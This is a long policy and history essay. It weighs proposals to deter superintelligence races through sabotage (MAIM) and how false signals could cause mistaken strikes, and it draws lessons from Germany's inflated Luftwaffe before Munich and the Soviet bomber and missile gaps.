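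Erica Lonergan (2025) points out in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* that a state cannot clearly threaten to punish the development of superintelligence if it cannot reliably tell when a rival is near it. She also cites Schelling's point that deterrence requires reassurance, because a rival that expects punishment anyway has no reason to comply. A state that sabotages harmless projects by mistake would therefore weaken its own deterrent, since its rival would gain less by holding back.

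David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence could cause human extinction, also doubts that the red line is usable. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), he writes that AI's contribution to AI research grows smoothly, so a state could approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack. Even developers often cannot predict their next model's abilities, and a foreign government has to judge them from a distance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope the threat of sabotage will push rivals to accept inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation it would need the inspections to detect.

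He also doubts that sabotage would stop a determined rival. After an attack on a model's training, developers can return to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the small sample of war games that Abecassis has seen, the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other, but this only slowed AI development.

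If sabotage only delays AI progress, each attack achieves less, which should make governments slower to launch one over a doubtful signal. But the threat of sabotage also deters less, and Abecassis expects that states would have to threaten much broader attacks to compensate. He prefers red lines much earlier in the process, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres, because outsiders can monitor both more easily. But these red lines would also delay the benefits of advanced AI.

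### The reply to the critics

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs are dangers of any race to superintelligence. States would misjudge each other and consider sabotage even if nobody had proposed MAIM, and inspections and agreed escalation steps would at least reduce the confusion. Hendrycks and Khoja also doubt that red lines must be exact. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly where that line lies, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. If warnings fail, a state can use limited sabotage to signal that its rival has gone too far.

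Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM did not create the problem of visibility, but its effect on mistaken strikes depends on which parts of it states adopt. Inspections would improve the evidence, making warning signs more common in dangerous cases and rarer in harmless ones. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect, and welcome, a change in international norms that would make sabotage of superintelligence projects easier to justify. That would lower C, the damage a government expects from striking. If C fell by half while L stayed the same, the threshold in the first example would fall from 10% to 5%. The government would then attack on the 7% estimate it reaches after hearing a claim that most of its distant rivals make. Mistaken strikes would therefore become more likely if states accepted sabotage before they had working inspections.

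Starting with small steps reduces the damage from a mistake. A government that disrupts one training run because of a false alarm can stop there, whereas one that has bombed a data centre may already be at war. But the victim may not see the attack as small. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a cyberattack that was damaging enough.

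They also describe the opposite error, in which China sincerely threatens to sabotage an American project and Washington thinks it is bluffing. The United States then continues, and China has to attack or back down. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, notes that China has issued many "final warnings" without following through. He thinks small acts of sabotage could convince Washington when more warnings would not.

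### How often states strike preventively

Rivals often worry about losing ground but have seldom attacked for that reason alone. Harvard political scientist Graham Allison counted 16 cases in the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war, but neither of the two since 1945 did. He counted only major rivalries, and the wars had many causes, so the count does not measure how often fear of decline leads to a preventive attack.

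The closest parallels to a strike on an AI project are attacks on nuclear programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. None of the three countries attacked had nuclear weapons. The United States never attacked the Chinese or Soviet programmes, even before the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. These cases suggest that governments strike when they expect that the target cannot retaliate on a ruinous scale. China and the United States could each retaliate on that scale.

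RAND, an American research institute, examined whether AI might be an exception, first in a working paper by Burdette and Demelash, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and then in a report, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. The research focused on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match or exceed human abilities across most tasks. The researchers judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, and found an attack more likely when a state wants to preserve its monopoly on AGI than when it wants to prevent a rival from gaining one.

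A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and may expect to win a conflict with few losses, so its threshold for attacking could be low. If RAND is right, a lagging state that falsely claims to have nearly caught up runs a greater risk of being attacked than one that falsely claims to be ahead.

In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) quotes RAND's four main influences on the decision to attack: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, its costs, and how inevitable a conflict with the rival seems. These correspond fairly closely to the quantities in the threshold. For example, a leader who thinks conflict is certain will put a higher value on L. According to the passages Clark quotes, the risk is greatest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. Clark sees a dilemma in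 this, because explaining to leaders how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack.

Delaney thinks an attack is more likely. He puts a 70% probability on China expecting an American monopoly on superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power. If it does expect this, he sees a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or force. Together these give 42%. He then puts a 60% chance on the United States backing down, which brings the overall probability to about 25%. These figures are personal judgements. They conflict with RAND's conclusion less than they seem to, because Delaney counts cyberattacks and covert damage to data centres and considers missile strikes much less likely, while RAND estimated the risk of war. On both accounts, a false signal is more likely to lead to sabotage than to bombing.

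A rival's nuclear weapons might not restrain a government that thought its survival was at stake. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* says it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over an apparently harmless activity in a nuclear-armed country. But it notes that Washington risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and suggests that a state might take that risk again if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. An exaggerated claim about self-improving AI would then be especially dangerous, because a frightened rival would already be watching for that development.

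In *Known Unknowns* (2014), the political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro studied how uncertainty leads to preventive war. In their model, peace holds when a state can see everything its rival invests in weapons, because the rival knows that a large build-up would bring an attack. When the state cannot see everything, the rival may be tempted to arm in secret, and the state may attack without conclusive evidence. The more effective a preventive war would be, the more likely a state is to launch one against a country that is not arming. Their example is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no stockpiles of the banned weapons Washington had cited.

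This result is awkward for MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying easy to sabotage. If Debs and Monteiro are right, that vulnerability is safe only when rivals can also see what the projects are doing. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that hardening data centres against attack could look like a drastic escalation. But according to Clark, RAND's researchers recommend dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centres so that no single attack could stop a country's progress. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, and would rather prepare the United States to withstand rivals' advances than restrict the pace of AI.

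Dispersing data centres makes them harder to watch, which can make a strike more likely, but also harder to destroy, which makes one less likely. In the concealment example, a programme that showed signs only 20% of the time left the government with an estimate of 14%, above its 10% threshold for striking. If dispersal also halved the chance that a strike would work, the threshold would rise to 20%, and the government would hold back without learning whether the programme was harmless.

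## Did Germany's exaggeration of its air force work before Munich?

A government may also hold back because it overestimates how much damage its rival could do in return. At Munich, on 29 and 30 September 1938, Britain and France agreed that Germany could take the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia, although France had a treaty duty to defend the Czechs. Many officials in both countries believed that the Luftwaffe, the German air force, could devastate their cities within weeks. Germany had encouraged that belief for three years, and it was false, at least for London.

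### From hiding an air force to inflating one

The 1919 Treaty of Versailles prohibited a German air force, and German governments spent the next 15 years secretly preparing one. *Long Term Deception* (Gordon, 2018) describes how they trained pilots at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union and paid for it from padded budgets. After Allied arms inspectors left in January 1927, they built airfields in areas that foreign military attachés seldom visited.

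After taking power in 1933, Hitler feared a preventive war. The historian Williamson Murray writes in ibiblio's *The Luftwaffe* that Hitler told his generals France would attack soon if it had any statesmen. That May an airline official, Robert Knauss, proposed deterring France and Poland with 400 four-engine bombers that could threaten their cities. German industry could not build them and could barely promise 1,000 aircraft of any kind, most of them trainers. But an air force could deter before it was ready to fight if foreigners thought it was ready. Overy (1992), in *Air Power and the Origins of Deterrence Theory before 1939*, calls this a "shop window" deterrent, meant to discourage other states from attacking while Germany finished rearming.

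Hitler revealed the Luftwaffe in March 1935. Later that month, he told the British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, and his colleague Anthony Eden in Berlin that Germany already had as many first-line aircraft (those in front-line squadrons) as Britain's home-based air force and would soon have as many as France's. The military history site Weapons and Warfare puts the Luftwaffe's true strength that month at about 500 aircraft, of which 200 were operational first-line types. Gordon writes that the ministers' meeting with Hitler never took place, but Hitler had only postponed it from earlier in March, claiming to have a cold.

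The Luftwaffe then tried to look like the force Hitler had described. According to Gordon, it repainted Ju 52 transport aircraft to look like new bombers and flew them in mass displays beside fighters that did not yet have suitable weapons. Its Do 17 bomber outran foreign fighters at air shows, but the display model was hand-built, and the production version had smaller engines and was much slower. Some concealment continued, with the He 111 bomber entering service as an airliner that had a smoking lounge in the space meant for bombs.

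Hermann Göring, the Luftwaffe's commander, wanted high numbers "to impress Hitler and to enable Hitler, in turn, to impress the world". Pursuing them weakened the real force. Göring refused advice to devote 20 to 30% of production to spare parts, and by 1938 depots held only 4 or 5% as many engines as were in service. Murray writes that units had to strip some aircraft to keep others flying.

### What the visitors reported

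Foreign airmen who toured German bases and factories often went home impressed. In October 1936 two officers of Britain's Royal Air Force (RAF), Herbert Rowley and Richard Atcherley, visited a fighter unit. They concluded that the Luftwaffe was "the most powerful in Europe", according to *Richard Atcherley in pre-WW2 Germany*. Six months earlier, the Luftwaffe's own staff had judged from a war game that their force was inferior to the French air force.

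The most important visitor was General Joseph Vuillemin, the head of the French air force, who arrived near Berlin on 16 August 1938, during the Czech crisis, to see air force sites and factories (Oorlogsbronnen, *General Vuillemin arrived in Berlin*, 1938). Phillips (2018), in *Eighty years ago Berlin shares plummet*, writes that the invitation was long-standing, but that the Germans were using that summer's army manoeuvres to show that they were ready to invade. Vuillemin told Paris that his force would barely survive a week against the Luftwaffe, though Murray gives the figure as two weeks.

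The American aviator Charles Lindbergh toured German aircraft factories in 1936 and 1937, and again in October 1938, just after Munich. The Germans let him fly their aircraft. Gordon writes that Lindbergh told Allied officials Germany was too strong for Britain and France to fight. A February 1939 newspaper report, held by the National Library of New Zealand, quotes the British politician Lord Lothian saying that Lindbergh briefed Sir Thomas Inskip, the minister who coordinated defence, shortly before the Czech crisis. Lindbergh also advised his own government. *Production Facilities Unequalled in the World*, a January 1939 report in Papers Past, says he estimated that Germany had about 10,000 first-line fighters and bombers.

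### What the Luftwaffe could do in 1938

German records give a very different picture. The table shows the figures that Murray reports for August 1938.

| | Crews authorised | Crews fully operational | Aircraft fit for service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | 1,409 | 378 | 49% |
| Fighters | 938 | 537 | 70% |
| Whole air force | 3,714 | 1,432 | 57% |

Lindbergh's figure was more than four times the number of fighter and bomber crews the Luftwaffe had authorised, and only 915 of those crews were fully operational. The crew figures come from a bad month, when many units were changing to new aircraft. By the end of September the Luftwaffe had made far more of its planes serviceable by cutting back flying and training, but it still had no reserves of first-line aircraft.

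Even with every aircraft working, the Luftwaffe would have struggled to do Britain serious harm. Overy points out that its medium bombers could not reach northern England until 1939. Bomb loads were small, and crews had only crude means of navigating and aiming. Germany had abandoned two four-engine bombers in 1936 because it had no engines powerful enough for them. In June 1938 its fuel stocks would have covered about four months of war. The bombers' first task in a war that autumn would have been to destroy the Czech air force and help the army advance.

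Luftwaffe officers knew this. In August 1938 a staff officer in the air fleet responsible for Britain expected its attacks to amount to "pin pricks". In late September the fleet's commander, General Felmy, warned the high command that a war of destruction against England seemed impossible with the means he had.

At least one senior British official took the threat from the German air force seriously before Munich. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State*, a telegram of May 1938, recounts a lunch between Joseph Kennedy, the American ambassador in London, and Sir Warren Fisher, the head of the civil service. Fisher told Kennedy that Germany was building an air force to demolish London in one blow and expected to settle a war with Britain within 30 days.

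### How much the fear mattered at Munich

Gordon gives the deception considerable weight, writing that the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, took Lindbergh's assessment to Munich and that inflated estimates may have made leaders reluctant to use force. Having the assessment does not show that Chamberlain acted on it, but he was thinking about German bombers. After meeting Hitler at Godesberg in September, he told his Cabinet that while flying home up the Thames, he had imagined them taking the same course.

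Murray nevertheless thinks that fear of the Luftwaffe was probably not decisive for Britain. By September, many leading advocates of concessions believed Britain and France could win a war, and the military chiefs had also grown confident about its eventual outcome. The foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, told the Cabinet that he could not justify an action that would cause "such untold suffering". Murray connects this reluctance with the memory of the First World War. A more accurate count of German bombers might not have changed the mind of a minister who expected to win but thought the war would cause too much suffering.

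Overy judges that the fear influenced both Chamberlain and the French prime minister, Édouard Daladier. But he also writes that on 28 September both would have gone to war if Germany had seized Czech territory by force. In Fearon's bargaining model, exaggeration raised the losses that Britain and France expected from war, and so raised the share of the prize they would give up to avoid one, though there was still a limit. Hitler gained the Sudetenland through negotiation, and might have faced war with Britain and France if he had invaded.

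The effect on France was stronger. In 1937 a French military leader had boasted that a "forest of guns" would keep German aircraft out of a land battle. Murray finds that the French panicked after Vuillemin's visit. The foreign minister, Georges Bonnet, warned the German ambassador that an attack on Czechoslovakia would mean war, but in the same conversation begged Germany not to force France to keep its promise to the Czechs.

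Yet France had reason to worry whatever the condition of the Luftwaffe. According to HistoryNet, the American ambassador to Paris, William Bullitt, told Lindbergh that the French air force was in poor condition. At the end of September a senior French general told the British military attaché that French cities had no defence, which he blamed on years of neglect. Vuillemin's forecast depended on the strength of both air forces, and he knew his own much better than the German one. Correcting his view of the Luftwaffe might have lengthened his forecast from one or two weeks to a few months, which would hardly have made France eager to fight.

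Public opinion also favoured a settlement. In late September Londoners dug trenches and collected gas masks. Overy adds that dread of war had limited British governments since at least the 1935 election, when they thought voters unlikely to accept more rearmament.

Britain's rearmament schedule was another argument for delay. In March 1938 the military chiefs warned that an air attack that year would do more damage than one in 1939, because fewer defences were ready. Some historians have concluded that Munich saved Britain from the Luftwaffe. Murray is unconvinced, since the Luftwaffe had made almost no preparations to attack Britain in 1938 and was much readier for war a year later. But Britain also gained from the delay, as its aircraft production was approaching Germany's by spring 1939 and overtook it in 1940.

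In his next chapter, Murray writes that the Luftwaffe's unreadiness contributed to Hitler's decision to negotiate instead of attacking. If so, Britain and France gave up the Sudetenland when Hitler had his own reasons to avoid war.

### What the exaggeration cost both sides later

Fear of German bombers made Britain arm. The RAF wanted a bomber fleet large enough to threaten retaliation, but from 1937 the government gave priority to fighters, on Inskip's argument that the air force's job was to stop Germany from knocking Britain out. After Munich it also ordered heavy bombers that could reach across Germany. Fear of the Luftwaffe also started the work on radar, but Hitler's boast to Simon did not, because British engineers had already detected an aircraft by radio in February 1935. In 1940 fighters guided by radar defeated the Luftwaffe over Britain, which it could attack in strength because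 Germany had captured bases in France and the Low Countries. Much of Britain's spending had answered a threat that was imaginary at the time but later became real.

But British planners prepared for the wrong opening to the war, partly because they overestimated the threat of an air attack on Britain. Overy writes that neither Britain nor France realised that the Luftwaffe was built mainly to support the army. The RAF kept its forces ready for a massive attack on Britain in 1939 that never came, which greatly limited the help it could give France in 1940.

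President Franklin Roosevelt believed that the Luftwaffe had intimidated Britain and France at Munich, and he pressed for a large American air force. Bullitt told him, "If you have enough airplanes you don't have to go to Berchtesgaden," referring to the mountain retreat where Chamberlain had first visited Hitler.

The Germans also drew wrong conclusions from Munich. Shortly afterwards Hitler demanded a fivefold increase in the Luftwaffe by 1942, which would have required 85% of the world's aviation fuel. Senior officers knew this was impossible, but Hans Jeschonnek, soon to be their chief of staff, told them it was their duty to support Hitler. Felmy admitted in 1939 that the Luftwaffe still had none of what it needed for a successful bombing campaign against Britain. But he thought the panic in London during the Munich crisis showed that a massive attack on the city might break British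 resistance.

Murray writes that most Luftwaffe leaders agreed that the threat of bombing would keep Britain and France out of a war in eastern Europe. Hitler expected much the same in 1939, partly because of his pact with the Soviet Union. He attacked Poland on 1 September, and Britain and France declared war two days later. Germany had impressed its rivals in 1938 but overestimated how long this would restrain them.

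### Why it led to a concession and why outsiders believed it

To the extent that the Luftwaffe caused the error at Munich, it led Britain and France to make a concession they didn't need to make. Hitler's claim that his air force had already matched Britain's discouraged an attack by making war look more dangerous. But his forecast that it would soon match France's could have provoked one, because it gave the French a reason to strike before that happened. A state that claims to be close to superintelligence could likewise give its rivals a reason to strike before it gets there. France did not attack, but Murray doubts that the Luftwaffe had much to do with that, and thinks that Hitler's diplomacy mattered more, especially his 1934 non-aggression pact with Poland.

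Outsiders had few ways to check German claims. *The German Air Force*, an independent estimate published in 1939, notes that sending information about the Luftwaffe abroad was high treason in Germany. The Germans also chose what visitors saw and watched where attachés travelled. Soviet leaders later had similar control over evidence when they exaggerated their bombers and missiles. Britain also failed to make the best use of the information it had. Wark (1984), in *British Military and Economic Intelligence*, finds that for most of the decade the military chiefs collected details from each service and from the economic analysts without attempting a synthesis. This left them poorly placed to notice that the Luftwaffe, which was supposedly about to destroy London, lacked the fuel and trained crews to do so.

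People also feared bombing because it was new and the wars in Spain, Ethiopia and China had given little clear evidence of its effects. The British Air Staff told the government to expect 20,000 casualties in London on the first day of an attack and 150,000 within a week. Britain's own assumption about the damage from each bomb affected such forecasts more than a few hundred extra German bombers did.

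The RAF was ready to believe that Germany could deliver a knock-out blow from the air because its own doctrine held that bombing industry and morale could win a war. Historians disagree on how far German airmen shared that belief. Overy stresses their scepticism and a manual that forbade terror attacks on cities, while Murray finds that most Luftwaffe leaders saw strategic bombing as their chief mission. Both agree that the Luftwaffe lacked the means to bomb Britain into surrender.

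British estimates of German air strength had earlier been too low. Roberta Wohlstetter, an American historian of intelligence whom Gordon cites, suggested that officials kept their figures low for much of the 1930s because higher ones would have obliged the government to act. By 1938, high estimates suited both those who wanted to avoid war and those who wanted more money for the RAF.

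## What did Khrushchev's bomber and missile claims do to American estimates?

Nikita Khrushchev, who emerged as Soviet leader after Stalin's death in 1953, exaggerated his long-range weapons much as Hitler had exaggerated the Luftwaffe, and foreigners had even fewer ways to check his claims. Westerners could not visit most of the Soviet Union. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by the former Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) analysts Bird and Bird, reports that Western governments had no spy with access to the missile programme for most of the 1950s. American estimates were too high for Soviet bombers from 1955 to 1957 and for Soviet missiles from 1957 to 1961. These episodes became known as the bomber gap and the missile gap because many Americans believed that their country had fallen behind.

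### Ten bombers over Moscow

The Bison was a four-engine Soviet jet bomber that American analysts thought could fly from Siberia to much of the United States and back. One appeared over Moscow's May Day parade in 1954. A year later, Western observers watching rehearsals for the next parade saw as many as ten flying in formation. According to *NSC Briefing* (1955), a paper for the National Security Council dated 27 April, the American Air Force reasoned that if ten were in the air at once, at least 17 existed, and that production had therefore begun in August 1954. It projected 55 Bisons by the end of 1955 and 247 by the end of 1957. The previous estimate had been 50 in service by the middle of 1957.

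In the better-known story, the Soviets are supposed to have flown the same aircraft past the reviewing stand repeatedly at the Aviation Day display that July. CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* says that "what appear to have been the same 10 aircraft" went round in different formations, so that observers thought they had seen at least 20 and assumed a fleet of up to 40. In one popular version, ten Bisons flew past and returned with eight more, while Arms Control Wonk (2012) describes ten bombers of two types passing six times. The historian Timothy Naftali, at a forum transcribed in JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, described a long loop beyond the horizon and gave no fixed number. The repeated fly-past probably happened, but the details are too uncertain to rely on.

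The alarm had already started. The Air Force had made its projection of 247 bombers in April, from ten aircraft that observers had seen together. The CIA history suggests that those ten were probably every Bison the Soviet Union had. If so, the Air Force's mistake was to raise the count from ten to seventeen on the assumption that a country never shows its whole fleet. At the May Day parade two years later, according to CIA's *1957 Soviet May Day Air Demonstration* (1957), observers again counted ten Bisons, along with nine of the newer Bear, a turboprop bomber.

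Even before Khrushchev's claims, American analysts had reasons to believe in a large Soviet bomber force. Verrier's *Overestimating Soviet Airpower* traces American overestimates back to the early 1940s. A National Intelligence Estimate of March 1956 acknowledged that the evidence was incomplete and "sometimes even fragmentary", and filled the gaps with the judgement that Soviet leaders would want to destroy American nuclear forces, would need bombers to do it, and so would build them. By then, the journalist Fred Kaplan told the JFK Library forum, analysts expected 500 Soviet heavy bombers by 1961 against about 100 American ones.

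The United States corrected its bomber projections fairly quickly. General Nathan Twining, the head of the American Air Force, toured Soviet air bases in 1956, and the TIME reporter who covered the trip concluded that the United States had been overrating Soviet airpower. The CIA's economists studied the bomber factories and showed that they could not be building aircraft at anything near the projected rate. Photographs from the U-2, a spy plane that flew above the reach of Soviet fighters, also helped, and by 1958 the projections were close to reality. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in all. Exact numbers remained hard to get, and *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964), by the CIA official who oversaw the national estimates, mentions that the CIA and the Air Force still disagreed about how many Bisons were operational.

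### From bombers to missiles

After the bomber estimate collapsed, analysts still believed that the Soviet Union was trying to gain the power to disarm the United States. Kaplan said that they concluded it had chosen missiles over bombers, and that the predicted figure stayed at 500.

American analysts had some real evidence of Soviet progress. On 26 August 1957 the Soviet news agency, TASS, truthfully announced the successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead between continents in about half an hour. Two days later a U-2 photographed the launch site at Tyuratam in Kazakhstan. On 4 October the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In a special estimate that December, analysts judged that the missile programme had extremely high priority, perhaps on a "crash" basis. According to the Arms Control Association's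 *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, the CIA projected in late 1957 that the Soviet Union would have 100 missiles by 1960. The 1958 national estimate also projected 100 in 1960, and 500 by 1961 or 1962.

On 5 February 1959 Khrushchev announced that "we have organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". He also said that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and that one could land in a chosen square 13,000 kilometres away. But the Soviet Union had no ICBM ready on a launcher in January 1960 and only four that summer. Its first ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-6, was a good rocket for launching satellites but a poor weapon. It burned a supercooled fuel that could not stay in the tanks for long, and each site needed a huge amount of supporting equipment. The Soviet leadership decided to deploy very few and wait for a better missile.

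According to Naftali, who has studied the Soviet records, Khrushchev exaggerated because he feared that the Americans would exploit his weakness. In late 1959, when Soviet leaders were discussing whether apartment blocks should have a fifth or a sixth floor, he decided that the country was spending too much on its armed forces and too little on consumers. He cut conventional forces and put the money into strategic missiles that would take years to develop, and in the meantime he needed the Americans to think he already had them. Naftali says the records contain no plan for a disarming first strike.

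Khrushchev's boasts reached the American analysts who estimated Soviet missile numbers. According to *Closing the Missile Gap*, a long-classified CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, Roland Inlow, the head of the CIA's guided missiles branch, reviewed the evidence in the winter of 1958–59 and found little that was new. Yet his January 1959 memorandum for the White House, and a further paper in June, accepted Soviet mass production of missiles as a fact.

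A panel of outside experts met in August 1959 and looked at test launches instead. These are hard to hide because the missiles fly a long way and American listening posts could pick up their signals. The panel had already counted ten tests and had expected 20 to 30 more by July, but the Soviets had made only 15. It concluded that the programme was moving at a "deliberate" pace, that the Soviets could deploy only ten missiles in the short term, and that they might have 400 to 500 by late 1962. The agencies approved the national estimate that followed in February 1960, and it dropped the idea of a crash programme. Analysts had no missile sites to count, so they worked from factory capacity, assuming the output of one plant for the low end of their range and two for the high end.

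The table gives the forecasts that successive estimates made for mid-1963, when the Soviet Union actually had 91 launchers.

| Date of estimate | Main or CIA forecast | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | 640 | 350 |
| August 1960 | 400 | 700 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |

Near-term forecasts were proportionally further off. In February 1960 the main estimate was that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961, but it had four.

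### How analysts learned the truth

By early 1960 the analysts knew that the Soviets were testing missiles but could not find any deployed ones. A working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch sites, many of them from a list that the Air Force had kept to itself. It confirmed one, the test range at Tyuratam, and rated four as possible. Inlow calculated from American experience that a programme of the predicted size would need up to half a million construction workers, and nobody had noticed them. The Air Force answered that the United States was looking in the wrong places, which was plausible because U-2s had photographed only part of the country. As Bird and Bird point out, the analysts had to prove a negative, and only pictures of every possible site could do so.

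President Dwight Eisenhower had stopped the U-2 flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly because of Soviet protests and hopes for arms control. After he allowed them again, Francis Gary Powers's flight on 1 May 1960 was meant to cover two of the suspected missile complexes, Plesetsk and Yur'ya. A Soviet missile shot Powers down, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended. That August's national estimate had 36 dissenting footnotes and a chart of three competing forecasts of the Soviet missile programme instead of a single one.

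The CIA had been developing a satellite, Corona, whose early launches had all failed. In August 1960 one returned a usable capsule of film, which covered more Soviet territory than all 24 U-2 flights together. The pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's, but the satellite could pass over the country repeatedly without risking a pilot. Analysts now use satellites to watch data centres for the same reason. In October an ICBM exploded on its pad at Tyuratam and killed Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces. Moscow Radio said he had died in an air crash. American analysts noticed an unusual number of aircraft flying to the range, followed by three months without a launch, and slowly worked out that the Soviets had been testing a new missile, the SS-7. That made it more likely that the Soviets had decided not to build many of the older missile.

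In May 1961 the CIA circulated a report from Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who spied for the Americans and British, that the missile gap was a hoax. Penkovsky said Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a tremendous programme when he had practically nothing, but warned that he would have many missiles in the end. Absher (2009), a former CIA analyst who worked on the national estimates, complains in *Mind-Sets and Missiles* that officials gave Penkovsky too little credit until satellite photographs bore him out. Some caution was reasonable, because Penkovsky could have been a plant sent to make a large missile force seem small.

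In June 1961, American intelligence still estimated that the Soviets had 50 to 100 ICBM launchers. Analysts left open whether the lack of evidence was due to Soviet secrecy or to a small deployment. Corona satellites photographed two missile complexes over the summer, and by September an outside panel had concluded that the Soviets had no more than 25 operational launch pads. A new estimate on 21 September put the force at 10 to 25 launchers, with no marked increase expected in the coming months. Even this estimate was too high, and the Air Force still disagreed about how fast the force would grow.

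### How much the bluff contributed

Bird and Bird attribute the missile gap to Soviet secrecy, thin intelligence, biased analysis, deceptive announcements, and the real success of the Soviet tests. The tests and the secrecy had the most influence on the official numbers. Parkinson and Potter trace the main error to an assumption that looked sound at the time, that a country testing a missile so persistently meant to deploy it widely. Analysts would probably have assumed this even if Khrushchev had said nothing about mass production.

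The timing also suggests that American analysts did not simply believe Khrushchev. He made his most explicit claim in February 1959, but the national estimate a year later was more moderate than those of 1957 and 1958, because the analysts had counted missile tests. The armed services also drew very different conclusions from the same boasts. In August 1960 the Air Force expected more than three times as many Soviet missiles by mid-1963 as the Army and Navy did.

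This disagreement followed the services' interests fairly closely. The Air Force would operate most of the bombers and missiles that Congress bought to match the Soviet force, while the Army and Navy competed with it for money. Bird and Bird think each service's estimates reflected its convictions about its share of the budget. That doesn't prove dishonesty, and the Air Force also had a coherent reason to expect more Soviet missiles. Its intelligence chief, General James Walsh, argued that Moscow wanted decisive military superiority and would not settle for deterrence.

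Worst-case reasoning also pushed the figures up. In January 1960 the secretary of defence, Thomas Gates, told Congress that analysts now estimated what the Soviets intended to build rather than what they could build. A week later, Senator Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing by demanding to know why the "yardstick" had changed, and his committees questioned the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, at length. In their view, the government had made a threat disappear by changing a definition. Kent later explained that the worst case appeals to intelligence officers because nobody can then accuse them of ignoring a danger. He thought the practice dangerous because policymakers either stop listening or get scared and do something drastic.

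Johnson and his fellow Democrat John Kennedy both wanted the presidency, and Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1958 and 1960. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *High Noon* (2012) says that Kennedy knew all along that his claim was false, because the CIA and the military had briefed him. This is hard to reconcile with the CIA's own preferred forecast in August 1960, which was 400 Soviet missiles by mid-1963. The Arms Control Association's account is more persuasive. It says that Kennedy used figures that the intelligence agencies later lowered, and that his fault was implying that a new president could quickly change the situation. Kennedy later joked on a secret White House tape that he was one of the patriotic and misguided men who had spread the myth.

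*Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (Horelick and Rush 1965), a study for RAND, gives the Soviet claims more prominence than the CIA's histories do. It describes a Soviet attempt to deceive the West about strategic weapons for political gain, and compares what Soviet leaders threatened with what they could have carried out. The difference in prominence is largely because the CIA's historians ask how analysts arrived at a number, a question to which the boasts were secondary, while Horelick and Rush look at how Moscow used the weapons in its foreign policy. The boasts mattered more there because they gave senators, journalists and allied governments a Soviet admission to quote when the classified evidence was thin or out of reach. Khrushchev also acted as if he were ahead, above all over Berlin. Naftali asks how a president without hard intelligence could have told voters that Khrushchev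 was bluffing.

American officials had considered the possibility of Soviet deception in the CIA's special national estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Deception* (1957), dated three months before the TASS announcement. But knowing that a rival can deceive does not help much without a way to check its claims. The Soviets had better information about the Americans. The historian John Prados told the JFK Library forum that they had recruited William Whalen, an Army colonel working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff who could see the national estimates, so Khrushchev could find out what American intelligence believed.

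### Why Washington called the bluff

Kennedy, by now president, received the new estimate during a crisis over Berlin. Khrushchev was threatening to give East Germany control over the routes into West Berlin, where American, British and French troops were stationed. In August 1961 the East Germans had built a wall through the city. If Khrushchev thought the Americans believed in Soviet superiority, he might push until he started a war.

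On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, disclosed the true balance in a speech to business leaders. He said that the forces the United States would have left after a Soviet surprise attack would be at least as strong as those the Soviets could use to make it. He also made clear that Washington could see through Soviet secrecy well enough not to take Moscow's boasts at face value, though he did not mention satellites. Much of this was already public, since the columnist Joseph Alsop had published the gist of the new estimate in September, but his column did not commit the government. Having a deputy secretary deliver the message probably made it less of a personal challenge than if the president had done so.

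The disclosure was meant to deter, and Khrushchev did not blockade West Berlin. It also humiliated him in front of his allies and his own generals. In *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a survey of the historical literature, Morgan (2023) describes the missile gap as Khrushchev's means of intimidating other governments, which he lost with Gilpatric's speech.

### A build-up, and a strike that stayed on paper

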